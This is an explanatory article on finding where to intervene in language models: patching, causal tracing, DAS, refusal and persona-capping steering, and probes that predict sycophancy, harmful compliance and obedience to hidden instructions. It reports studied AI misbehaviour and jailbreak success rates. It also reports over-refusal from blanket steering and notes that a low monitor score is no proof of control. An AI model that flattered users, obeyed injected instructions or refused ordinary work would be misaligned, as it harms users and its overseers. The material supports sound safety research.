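Some attempts to steer models away from invented facts may have failed because they intervened in the wrong place, such as a layer too late to matter. Researchers could read a working direction for output format in Gemma 2 2B directly from the model's final weights, but for most behaviours they have to search. They developed the main search methods on factual recall, because a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown" has one right answer and is easy to score.

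### Sufficient and necessary places

A place in a model is sufficient for a behaviour if changing it is enough to produce the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. If two attention heads can each supply the answer "Seattle" on their own, either head is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other can still supply the answer. If the model instead needs one head to supply the landmark and another to supply the fact that the question is about a city, both heads are necessary, but neither is sufficient on its own.

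*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two arrangements of attention heads to OR and AND gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior (OR), an experiment that removes one head at a time will miss both. If the behavior needs both heads (AND), an experiment that restores one head at a time will miss both.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found what looked like backup routes in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70% of the loss.

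*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation, based partly on a task where the model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Some components that looked like backups in that task were counterweights, which were already opposing the main component before it was removed. If the main component adds 10 to an answer's score and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 7, the net contribution is 3. Removing the main component also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by only 3, just as if a backup had supplied the other 7.

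An operator who wants a model to refuse needs a place where intervening is sufficient to cause a refusal. Preventing a behaviour by removing something instead requires a place that is necessary for that behaviour, or blocking every route that can produce it.

### Activation patching

The standard test is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

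1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved clean one. The later layers then continue from there.

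The result is the fraction of the lost probability that the clean activation recovers:

recovered fraction = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.65 in the restored run. Restoring this one activation recovers 0.60 of the 0.75 lost probability, or 80%, so it is nearly sufficient to restore the answer. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows how much of the answer each activation can recover. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run instead tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer.

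The components that patching identifies depend on how the two prompts differ. Replacing "The Colosseum" with "The Louvre" shows where the model handles the landmark, while replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows where it selects which fact to recall. Patching can't detect components that respond to both prompts in the same way, and the results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a similar prompt instead of noise because it lets researchers change one property and keep the others fixed.

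### Gradient shortcuts

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every place tested. A model with 32 layers and a 20-token prompt has 640 activations in the residual stream, which is manageable. But researchers may also want to test the connection between each pair of attention heads in different layers. If each layer has 32 heads, there are about half a million such pairs.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

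estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

A single backward pass, from the output towards the input, computes the gradient for every place. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives the total computation as two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

The estimate can be poor because the replacement isn't a small change. Suppose the probability of the right answer is the sigmoid of some score, and patching raises that score from −3 to 1. The probability rises from 0.05 to 0.73, a gain of 0.68. But the gradient at −3 is only about 0.045, so the estimated gain is 4 × 0.045 = 0.18. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at several points between the original and patched values. With five evenly spaced points, it estimates a gain of 0.69.

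### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points, or almost half. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

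To test whether tracing had found where the model stored the fact, researchers edited the weights of one middle MLP layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. The edits usually worked, which seemed to confirm the location.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers with the largest tracing effect, as it should if tracing shows where to edit. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for these edits, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

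Tracing may have explained little because the edits nearly always worked. They achieved over 96% of the possible change on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, reinforcing them and using other editing methods. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

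Both results can be true because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 2 to the score for "Seattle". Tracing will find those layers. An edit that makes layer 12 add 10 to the score for "Paris" will still change the answer, even though layer 12 stored nothing about the Space Needle. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng's team had conjectured something similar about the middle MLP layers.

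Later work has found that tracing's usefulness depends on the model and the method. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that patching single layers in LLaMA-2 13B had almost no effect at any depth, so there may be no single layer where an intervention works. In audio-generating models, *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering worked better when limited to the layers patching identified, while methods that changed the model's weights did worse with the same restriction. This is encouraging for live systems, where interventions usually change activations, but results from audio models may not apply to language models.

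### Searching for part of an activation

An activation for "Paris" contains information about its country, continent and language, and replacing the whole activation with one for "Tokyo" may change all three. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace, a small set of directions that carries only one of them:

new activation = x + P(x_s − x)

Here x is the activation for Paris, x_s is the activation for Tokyo, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in the subspace. If x is (2, 1, 5), x_s is (6, 4, 3) and the subspace covers only the first number, the result is (6, 1, 5). DAS, unlike a probe, is trained on the effects of interventions. It adjusts P until the swap changes the model's answers as intended, for instance so that the model places Paris in Asia but still gives French as the language spoken there.

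However, the training can exaggerate those effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, investigated why swapping a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation. Suppose two activations differ by (2, 2), and the output responds to the two numbers with strengths 3 and −1. Swapping both numbers changes the output by 6 − 2 = 4, but swapping only the first changes it by 6. The part has a larger effect because it leaves out the second number, which has the opposite effect. A larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the part represents the concept more cleanly.

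In one test on film reviews, swapping a single learned direction had three times the effect of swapping the model's whole final activation. Most of this excess disappeared when the researchers trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects. They recommend comparing a direction's effect with that of swapping the whole activation at the same place.

### A benchmark for the search methods

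Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on shared tasks. One part of the benchmark looks for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. The researchers keep a circuit's activations and replace all the others with activations from a different prompt. The score measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. These are the results for a task in which one of two people gives the other an apple and the model has to name the recipient:

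| Search method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Similarity between activations, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

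The shortcuts did surprisingly well. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, perhaps because it was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss backup routes. The method without interventions did worse than random on Llama.

The other part of the benchmark looks for the place that holds a particular concept. For facts about cities, a good intervention changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. About half the tests require the answer to change, so an intervention that did nothing would score roughly 50%. The table shows each method's success rate at its best layer in Gemma 2 2B:

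| What the researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% |
| Selected numbers from the activation | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| Selected SAE features | 72% | 56% | 59% |
| Whole activation | 62% | 57% | 56% |

DAS did best, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that learned its directions from examples of the desired result. It still failed a third of its tests on countries. SAE features did no better overall than the activation's raw values, which is consistent with the features' weak record as detectors.

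*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods improved substantially on the earlier methods in a follow-up competition. But a more flexible method may itself learn to perform part of the task. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that this risk has come up even with linear methods.

### Can causal places make better detectors?

A gate doesn't need a causal signal, but a causal signal might be more reliable when prompts change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They used DAS to identify a part of the activation that causes the answer. In one method, called counterfactual simulation, they copied that part from a new prompt into several prompts that the model was known to answer correctly. If the answers changed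 as expected, the model was probably using its normal mechanism on the new prompt, and its answer to that prompt was probably right.

The table gives the AUROC for facts about cities and other entities. The researchers trained the methods on familiar prompts, then changed either the language or the worked examples in the prompt.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Another language | New worked examples |
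|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence, best version | 0.836 | 0.908 | 0.739 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.895 | 0.808 | 0.858 |
| Probe on the causal place | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.917 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.931 |

The two probes did equally well on familiar prompts, so an ordinary test wouldn't have shown that one was more robust. Across five tasks with two changes each, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten cases and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It did worse than the confidence method on an instruction-following task with longer prompts, scoring 0.860 against 0.931.

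Counterfactual simulation is too slow for an inline gate because it generates several extra answers for each check. Once researchers have found the place where an intervention works, a probe there needs no more compute than any other probe. The search may therefore be worthwhile for a detector that has to handle unfamiliar prompts, even if nobody plans to steer the model. But the search requires some knowledge of how the model solves the task, and it helped less on exam questions that shared little except their multiple-choice format.

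### Choosing a layer for steering

The best layer for a detector can be a bad choice for steering. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, compared ways of choosing a layer without trying each one. They steered models towards six personality traits and measured the average probability of an answer that matched the trait:

| Model | No steering | Layer that best separates the examples | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
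|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 72.8% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 61.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% |

On Qwen 3B, steering at the layer with the clearest separation was worse than not steering. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, also checks whether the differences between paired examples point the same way. TopoSteer ranks layers higher when those differences are widely spread. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, some of which steered two or three layers at once, but this counts the better of two versions of TopoSteer each time. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one.

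Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose layers by testing them. They steered Llama 3.1 8B as it processed a transcript, asked it whether the transcript showed a certain behaviour, and measured the change in its preference for "yes" over "no". For deception, detection worked best at layer 12 and steering worked best on the block of layers 11 to 15. For high-stakes conversations and sycophancy, detection worked best at layers 20 and 19 respectively, but steering worked best on the block of layers 6 to 10 for both.

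This test shows how steering changes the model's judgement of a transcript, but that change may not affect what the model writes. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the strongest steering shifted the model's preference between yes and no by more than the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. But when a language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 for the same behaviour, the average rose only from 1.67 to 2.38.

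Patching can also miss places where steering works. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave Llama examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the answers shuffled. Copying in the activation from a correct prompt at one layer had almost no effect. Adding a steering vector at the same layer achieved 82% of the effect of copying the correct activations at that layer and all later ones. However, the vector was 26 times as long as the natural difference between the activations, and 77 times as long in a similar test on Qwen. The steering therefore worked without reproducing the model's normal activation at that layer.

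In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down its current state after each move in a simple puzzle. Changing 16 directions at one token made the model continue from a different state in 80% of cases in one version and 91% in another. Changing a random subspace of the same size did so in about 2% of cases. Developers might therefore be able to train a sufficient intervention point into a model instead of searching for one.

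### Requirements for a live system

A place that works in an experiment has to pass further tests before an operator can rely on it:

| Requirement | What to test |
|---|---|
| It works across prompts | New wordings, languages and conversation lengths that played no part in the search |
| It is early enough | Whether the detector finishes before the model reaches the steering layer |
| Its strength is known | The range between a push that does nothing and one that spoils the text |
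| It has small side effects | Accuracy, fluency and refusals on unrelated prompts |
| It survives model updates | All of the above, repeated whenever the weights change |

Timing is a problem for two of the behaviours that Bajwa and Poesio studied. If a detector fires at layer 20, the current token has already passed layers 6 to 10, so the system can steer only from the next token onwards unless it repeats the step or uses a less accurate detector in an earlier layer.

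An intervention may work only within a narrow range of strengths. In tests of sycophancy about arithmetic, an intervention half the size of the gap between candid and sycophantic replies left the text coherent, at 9.21 out of 10. An intervention the size of the whole gap made the replies very sycophantic but reduced coherence to 4.17, and doubling it again reduced coherence to 1.

Changing less of the model can reduce side effects. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) limited steering to a few attention heads and a subspace related to the target property. This matched or beat other methods at reducing toxicity and sycophancy, and better preserved the models' general abilities. The best layers to steer may also vary between prompts. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that chooses layers for each prompt, which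 adds work before the reply can begin.

Training can change where an intervention works best, even when the architecture stays the same. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two diffusion language models that have the same architecture but different training objectives. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in stages instead of writing it from left to right. One of the two responded best to steering in layers 5 to 7, and the other in layers 8 to 10. An update to a deployed model may change it much less than a different training objective would, but the operator would need to check whether the best layers had moved.

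All these tests need controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining restoration with removal, testing on held-out prompts, and patching unrelated activations to see whether any change would have the same effect. Another useful control is to intervene at randomly chosen places. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering Gemma 2 9B gave an average accuracy of 83.96% when the paper's own method was used to select parts of the activations, and 79.08% when the parts were chosen at random. Choosing the parts that differed most between contrasting examples gave 83.12%. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding bad places.

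Researchers also need to test whether the steering vector's direction matters, by comparing it with other vectors of the same length. Shih and colleagues found that only the vector for the right task worked well on Llama. On Qwen, that vector produced 54% of the reference effect, compared with 18% for a random direction, which suggests that the direction mattered. However, three other directions, including a vector for a different task, produced 61% to 67%.

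## Changing activations only when a detector fires

Li and colleagues' truthfulness steering changed the activations in every reply, including replies that were already correct. A system can instead join steering to a detector, so that it changes activations only when there is a sign of trouble:

if s(x) > τ, replace x with x + αv

Here s(x) is the detector's score, τ is the threshold, v is the steering direction and α is the steering strength. For a linear probe, s(x) depends on w·x, where w is the probe's direction. Often w and v should differ, because the direction that best detects a behaviour can be poor for controlling it. They can also belong to different layers.

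The trigger protects most harmless replies, but steering can't repair anything the detector misses. Some systems vary the strength of the steering instead of switching it on and off. *Dr. No* (2026) steers models that answer questions about images so that they decline questions they can't answer. Steering every input equally may make the model decline answerable questions too, so a gated version sets the strength from the model's own SAE features for declining and steers weakly when those features give weak evidence.

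### Refusing harmful prompts

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built an early system of this kind from two vectors. For the behaviour vector v, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with typical openings of refusals ("Sorry I can't") and of compliant replies ("Sure! Let me") to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over each opening and took the direction along which these averages varied most. For the condition vector c, they did the same with 4,050 harmful prompts and a set of ordinary ones, but averaged over the whole prompt.

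The detector measures how closely an activation lines up with c. Apart from a non-linear adjustment, its score is:

s(x) = |x·c| / (|x| |c|)

The score ignores which way x points along c, so harmful prompts may score either higher or lower than harmless ones. A search over labelled prompts determines the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search gave layer 7, with scores below 0.048 counted as harmful. The system checks the prompt once, during prefill. If the score is on the harmful side, the system adds v at selected layers for every token of the reply.

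Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Each cell shows the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones:

| Model | No steering | Steering every reply | Conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19% / 1% | 98% / 92% | 83% / 2% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46% / 0% | 100% / 96% | 91% / 2% |
| Zephyr Beta | 36% / 0% | 99% / 95% | 88% / 7% |
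| Danube 3 | 46% / 1% | 77% / 46% | 70% / 2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81% / 3% | 84% / 81% | 87% / 3% |
| Average of all seven | 44% / 2% | 93% / 85% | 84% / 4% |

Steering every reply made most of the models useless. Steering only when the detector fired brought refusals of harmless prompts almost back to normal, but it also reduced refusals of harmful prompts by about nine percentage points. These results provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because a language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on the same benchmark used for the test.

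If the aim is a refusal, steering may also be unnecessary, because the software can send a fixed refusal as soon as the detector fires. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared the two methods on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that doesn't use attention. Detector-triggered steering reduced the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 98% to 5%, and a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector worked just as well.

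Their system also checks only the prompt, because the tokens generated after a flagged prompt score as harmful too. In any design that checks every token, the detector would keep firing and push the whole reply further towards refusal.

Conditional steering therefore needs to offer something that a gate can't, such as a useful reply in place of a bad one.

### Keeping a model in character

Activation capping tries to do this for models that slip out of their usual role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three open models to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model fully played the part, and did the same for its ordinary replies. The assistant axis is the difference:

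v = average for ordinary replies − average for role-playing replies

An activation's position on this axis, x·v, shows how much the model is behaving like its usual helpful self. In simulated conversations, this value stayed fairly steady when users asked for help with code, but fell when they confided in the model about emotional problems or pressed it to reflect on its own nature.

A low position isn't harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the usual assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Across many roles, though, the position after one turn had a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn.

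Capping sets a minimum position, τ:

x′ = x − v·min(x·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and τ is 2. An activation of (1, 0.5) has a position of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is 1 too low. The formula adds v once, giving (1.6, 1.3), whose position is 2. An activation already at 2.5 doesn't change. The formula is the general rule with the same direction for reading and steering, and a strength equal to the shortfall. Anthropic, which took part in the research, prefers this method to constant steering because pushing every reply towards the assistant could reduce the model's abilities.

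Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character, and on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on the benchmarks. Anthropic's summary gives a lower figure of "roughly 50%".

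Jailbreaks of this kind worked 65% to 89% of the time on the original models. After a 60% reduction, about 26% to 35% would still succeed. The researchers also chose the settings using these same tests, which may slightly inflate the result.

The case for capping is strongest in conversations where a refusal would be a poor response. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama, withdrew from other people and hinted at suicide, and the model replied with encouragement. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model treated the hint as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Stopping the conversation would have prevented the harmful reply but left the user without help.

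Capping may often interfere with ordinary assistant replies because its threshold is close to their average position. If those replies are spread evenly around their average, about half would fall below the threshold, although most would need only a small change. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its usual character.

The threshold also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Capping with a threshold set on English would alter the model's default state in all 30 other languages, usually by more in languages with less text on the web. They calculated this from uncapped activations,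 so the result doesn't show whether capping would make the replies worse.

The English direction itself transferred better. In a separate test on persona jailbreaks in nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant persona cut the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. The English direction worked about as well as each language's own.

Capping is still a research method. Lu and colleagues call putting it into production an open challenge, and Anthropic released a demonstration of it on open models. The probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described for production trigger gates rather than cap activations.

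### Acting before the behaviour appears

A detector that fires once the model has started to flatter a user leaves little time for steering. Models that reason in writing can be steered earlier, because they often reach the decision gradually. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested whether probes could predict that decision.

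To label the training data, they cut responses off after each sentence, had the model finish each one at least ten times, and counted how often the behaviour appeared. If seven of ten continuations help with a harmful request, the label at that point is 0.7. Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. For one harmful request, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied 70% of the time after an opening beginning "Okay, so I need to", but only 40% after one beginning "Alright, so I need to".

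The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activation at the end of each sentence. Across four models and six behaviours, the probe predicted whether the behaviour was more than 50% likely with 64% to 91% accuracy.

An identical probe trained only on activations from the final answers predicted the behaviour much less well during the reasoning, though the gap narrowed towards the end and disappeared in the answers themselves. A finished answer already contains the behaviour, so a probe can succeed by recognising signs such as an apology or the first step of a recipe. Early reasoning contains few of these signs, even when the model is already likely to comply. Steering vectors are also usually built by averaging activations over finished answers, so they may capture signs of the completed behaviour instead of the tendency that leads to it.

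Kortukov and colleagues used their predictions to choose text, leaving the activations unchanged. At each step, the model writes ten candidates for the next sentence. A small neural probe scores each one for the future behaviour, and the system keeps the candidate with the lowest score. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred before and after:

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
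|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with a user who is in the wrong | 70% → 14% | 70% → 33% | 59% → 43% | 66% → 40% |
| Helping with a harmful request | 70% → 29% | 48% → 36% | 16% → 3% | 52% → 32% |
| Obeying an instruction hidden in data | 62% → 28% | 79% → 73% | 85% → 58% | 86% → 78% |
| Preferring a smaller, earlier reward | 46% → 5% | 26% → 4% | 24% → 10% | 18% → 3% |

The effect was large in some cases and slight in others, such as hidden instructions in Qwen3-14B. Damage to the text was usually small. Adding a conventional steering vector to gpt-oss-20b had a stronger effect on three of the six behaviours, but it ruined almost all the replies for the other three. The two methods could therefore complement each other.

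Writing ten candidates for every sentence means generating roughly ten times as much text, although choosing between two already helped. An operator could generate less by requesting alternatives only when the probe predicts trouble. Kortukov and colleagues mention varying the number of candidates as future work.

However, predicting an event doesn't guarantee better control. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tried to stop Qwen3-1.7B from checking its mathematics more than necessary. Vitenko built a steering vector by taking natural language autoencoder descriptions of moments when the model was about to express doubt and editing them to predict the next step of the solution instead. Adding the vector at paragraph breaks shortened responses to simple problems by 46% and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

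A probe could predict, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the model was about to make a check that would turn a wrong answer into a right one. But two attempts to steer more selectively, so as to leave these useful checks alone, didn't improve the balance between length and accuracy.

### Repairs and damage in a million replies

Suppose a model writes one million replies and 1% of them are bad. A detector catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Steering turns a bad reply into a good one 60% of the time.

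The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 bad replies, and steering repairs 5,400 of them. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 good replies, so steering alters more good replies than it repairs bad ones. The table compares this with steering every reply and with a gate that uses the same detector:

| Outcome | Steer every reply | Steer flagged replies | Refuse flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies repaired | 6,000 | 5,400 | 0 |
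| Bad replies refused | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Bad replies that reach users | 4,000 | 4,600 | 1,000 |
| Good replies altered | 990,000 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Good replies refused | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

With the detector, steering repairs 600 fewer bad replies but leaves 980,100 more good replies alone. The gate lets through far fewer bad replies than either kind of steering, but users get no answer when it flags a reply.

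The better choice depends on how harmful a bad reply is. Let a wrongful refusal cost 1 unit and a bad reply cost k units. Suppose steering spoils a fraction d of the good replies it alters, and each spoiled reply also costs 1. If the bad replies are answers to people seeking weapons, refusing those people costs nothing, and the totals are:

gate = 1,000k + 9,900

steering = 4,600k + 9,900d

If d is 0.2, steering is better than the gate only when k is below 2.2. Helping someone build a weapon is far more than twice as bad as refusing a chemistry student, so an operator should use the gate.

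Flattery is different because the people who receive bad replies usually asked a legitimate question. Refusing them adds another 9,000 units of harm, which raises the break-even value of k to 4.7. A flattering answer may well be less than 4.7 times as bad as no answer, so steering could be the better choice.

In this example, the steering is the weaker part of the system. A perfect detector would raise the number of repairs only to 6,000, while steering that worked 90% of the time would raise it to 8,100.

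### Side effects on other behaviour

The fraction d is hard to estimate because steering can change a reply in ways unrelated to the target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing initiative or refusing. The researchers steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards 47 to 52 of these behaviours, one at a time and at several strengths. A separate language model rated every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

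Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of steering strengths, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine. Much of this was a shared shift towards either longer, more explanatory replies or shorter, blunter ones.

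Two behaviours also affected each other in opposite ways in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector nearly at right angles to the refusal direction can still weaken refusals.

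Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates how a change to the activations affects later layers and then applies a probe for each behaviour. In 68% to 78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken the other behaviour. The method could help an operator decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

Triggered steering limits these effects to flagged replies, but it still applies at full strength to each one. The operator therefore needs to test separately whether steering repairs bad replies and how much it harms good replies flagged by mistake. An average over all traffic would hide the damage, because in the example steering could ruin all 9,900 false alarms and still lower quality in only about 1% of replies.

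### Measuring success without the detector

An operator might be tempted to judge the steering by watching the detector's score fall. For a linear probe, adding αv changes the raw score by:

change in score = α w·v

As in the earlier three-number example, pushing against the probe's direction lowers the score regardless of what the model writes afterwards. Steering in a different direction doesn't fully solve the problem, because the score still falls whenever w·v is negative. A detector in a later layer isn't independent of the steering either, because the running sum it reads includes the added vector.

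Capping raises every position below τ on the axis to τ, so a chart of the capped positions would show no drift below τ, even in conversations where the model was still playing a harmful character. The uncapped positions show when the system acted, but they don't show whether capping helped.

A similar problem arises in training. Zhou and Tao (2026) found in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a low monitor reading doesn't show that the behaviour is under control, so developers need to check the behaviour itself separately.

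On a live system, the operator can check steering by comparing replies generated with and without it. For each reply the detector flags in a random sample of traffic, the operator generates both versions, and a person or a separate language model judges them without knowing which is which. In the million-reply example, 48% of the flagged replies are bad without steering. If steering fixes 60% of those and makes no good replies bad, 19% are bad with it. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a difference that large.

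The judge can make mistakes too, so people need to check some of its verdicts. Lu and colleagues compared their judge's ratings of harmful replies with a person's on 200 examples and found 91.6% agreement.

After steering a flagged reply, the system could also hold it back until an independent text monitor has checked it, and refuse if the reply fails the check. If the monitor caught 90% of the 3,600 failed repairs, 360 would get through. Together with the 1,000 replies that the probe missed, 1,360 bad replies would reach users instead of 4,600. Users would still receive the 5,400 repaired answers, apart from any that the monitor wrongly blocked. The check would delay 18,900 replies, less than 2% of the total.
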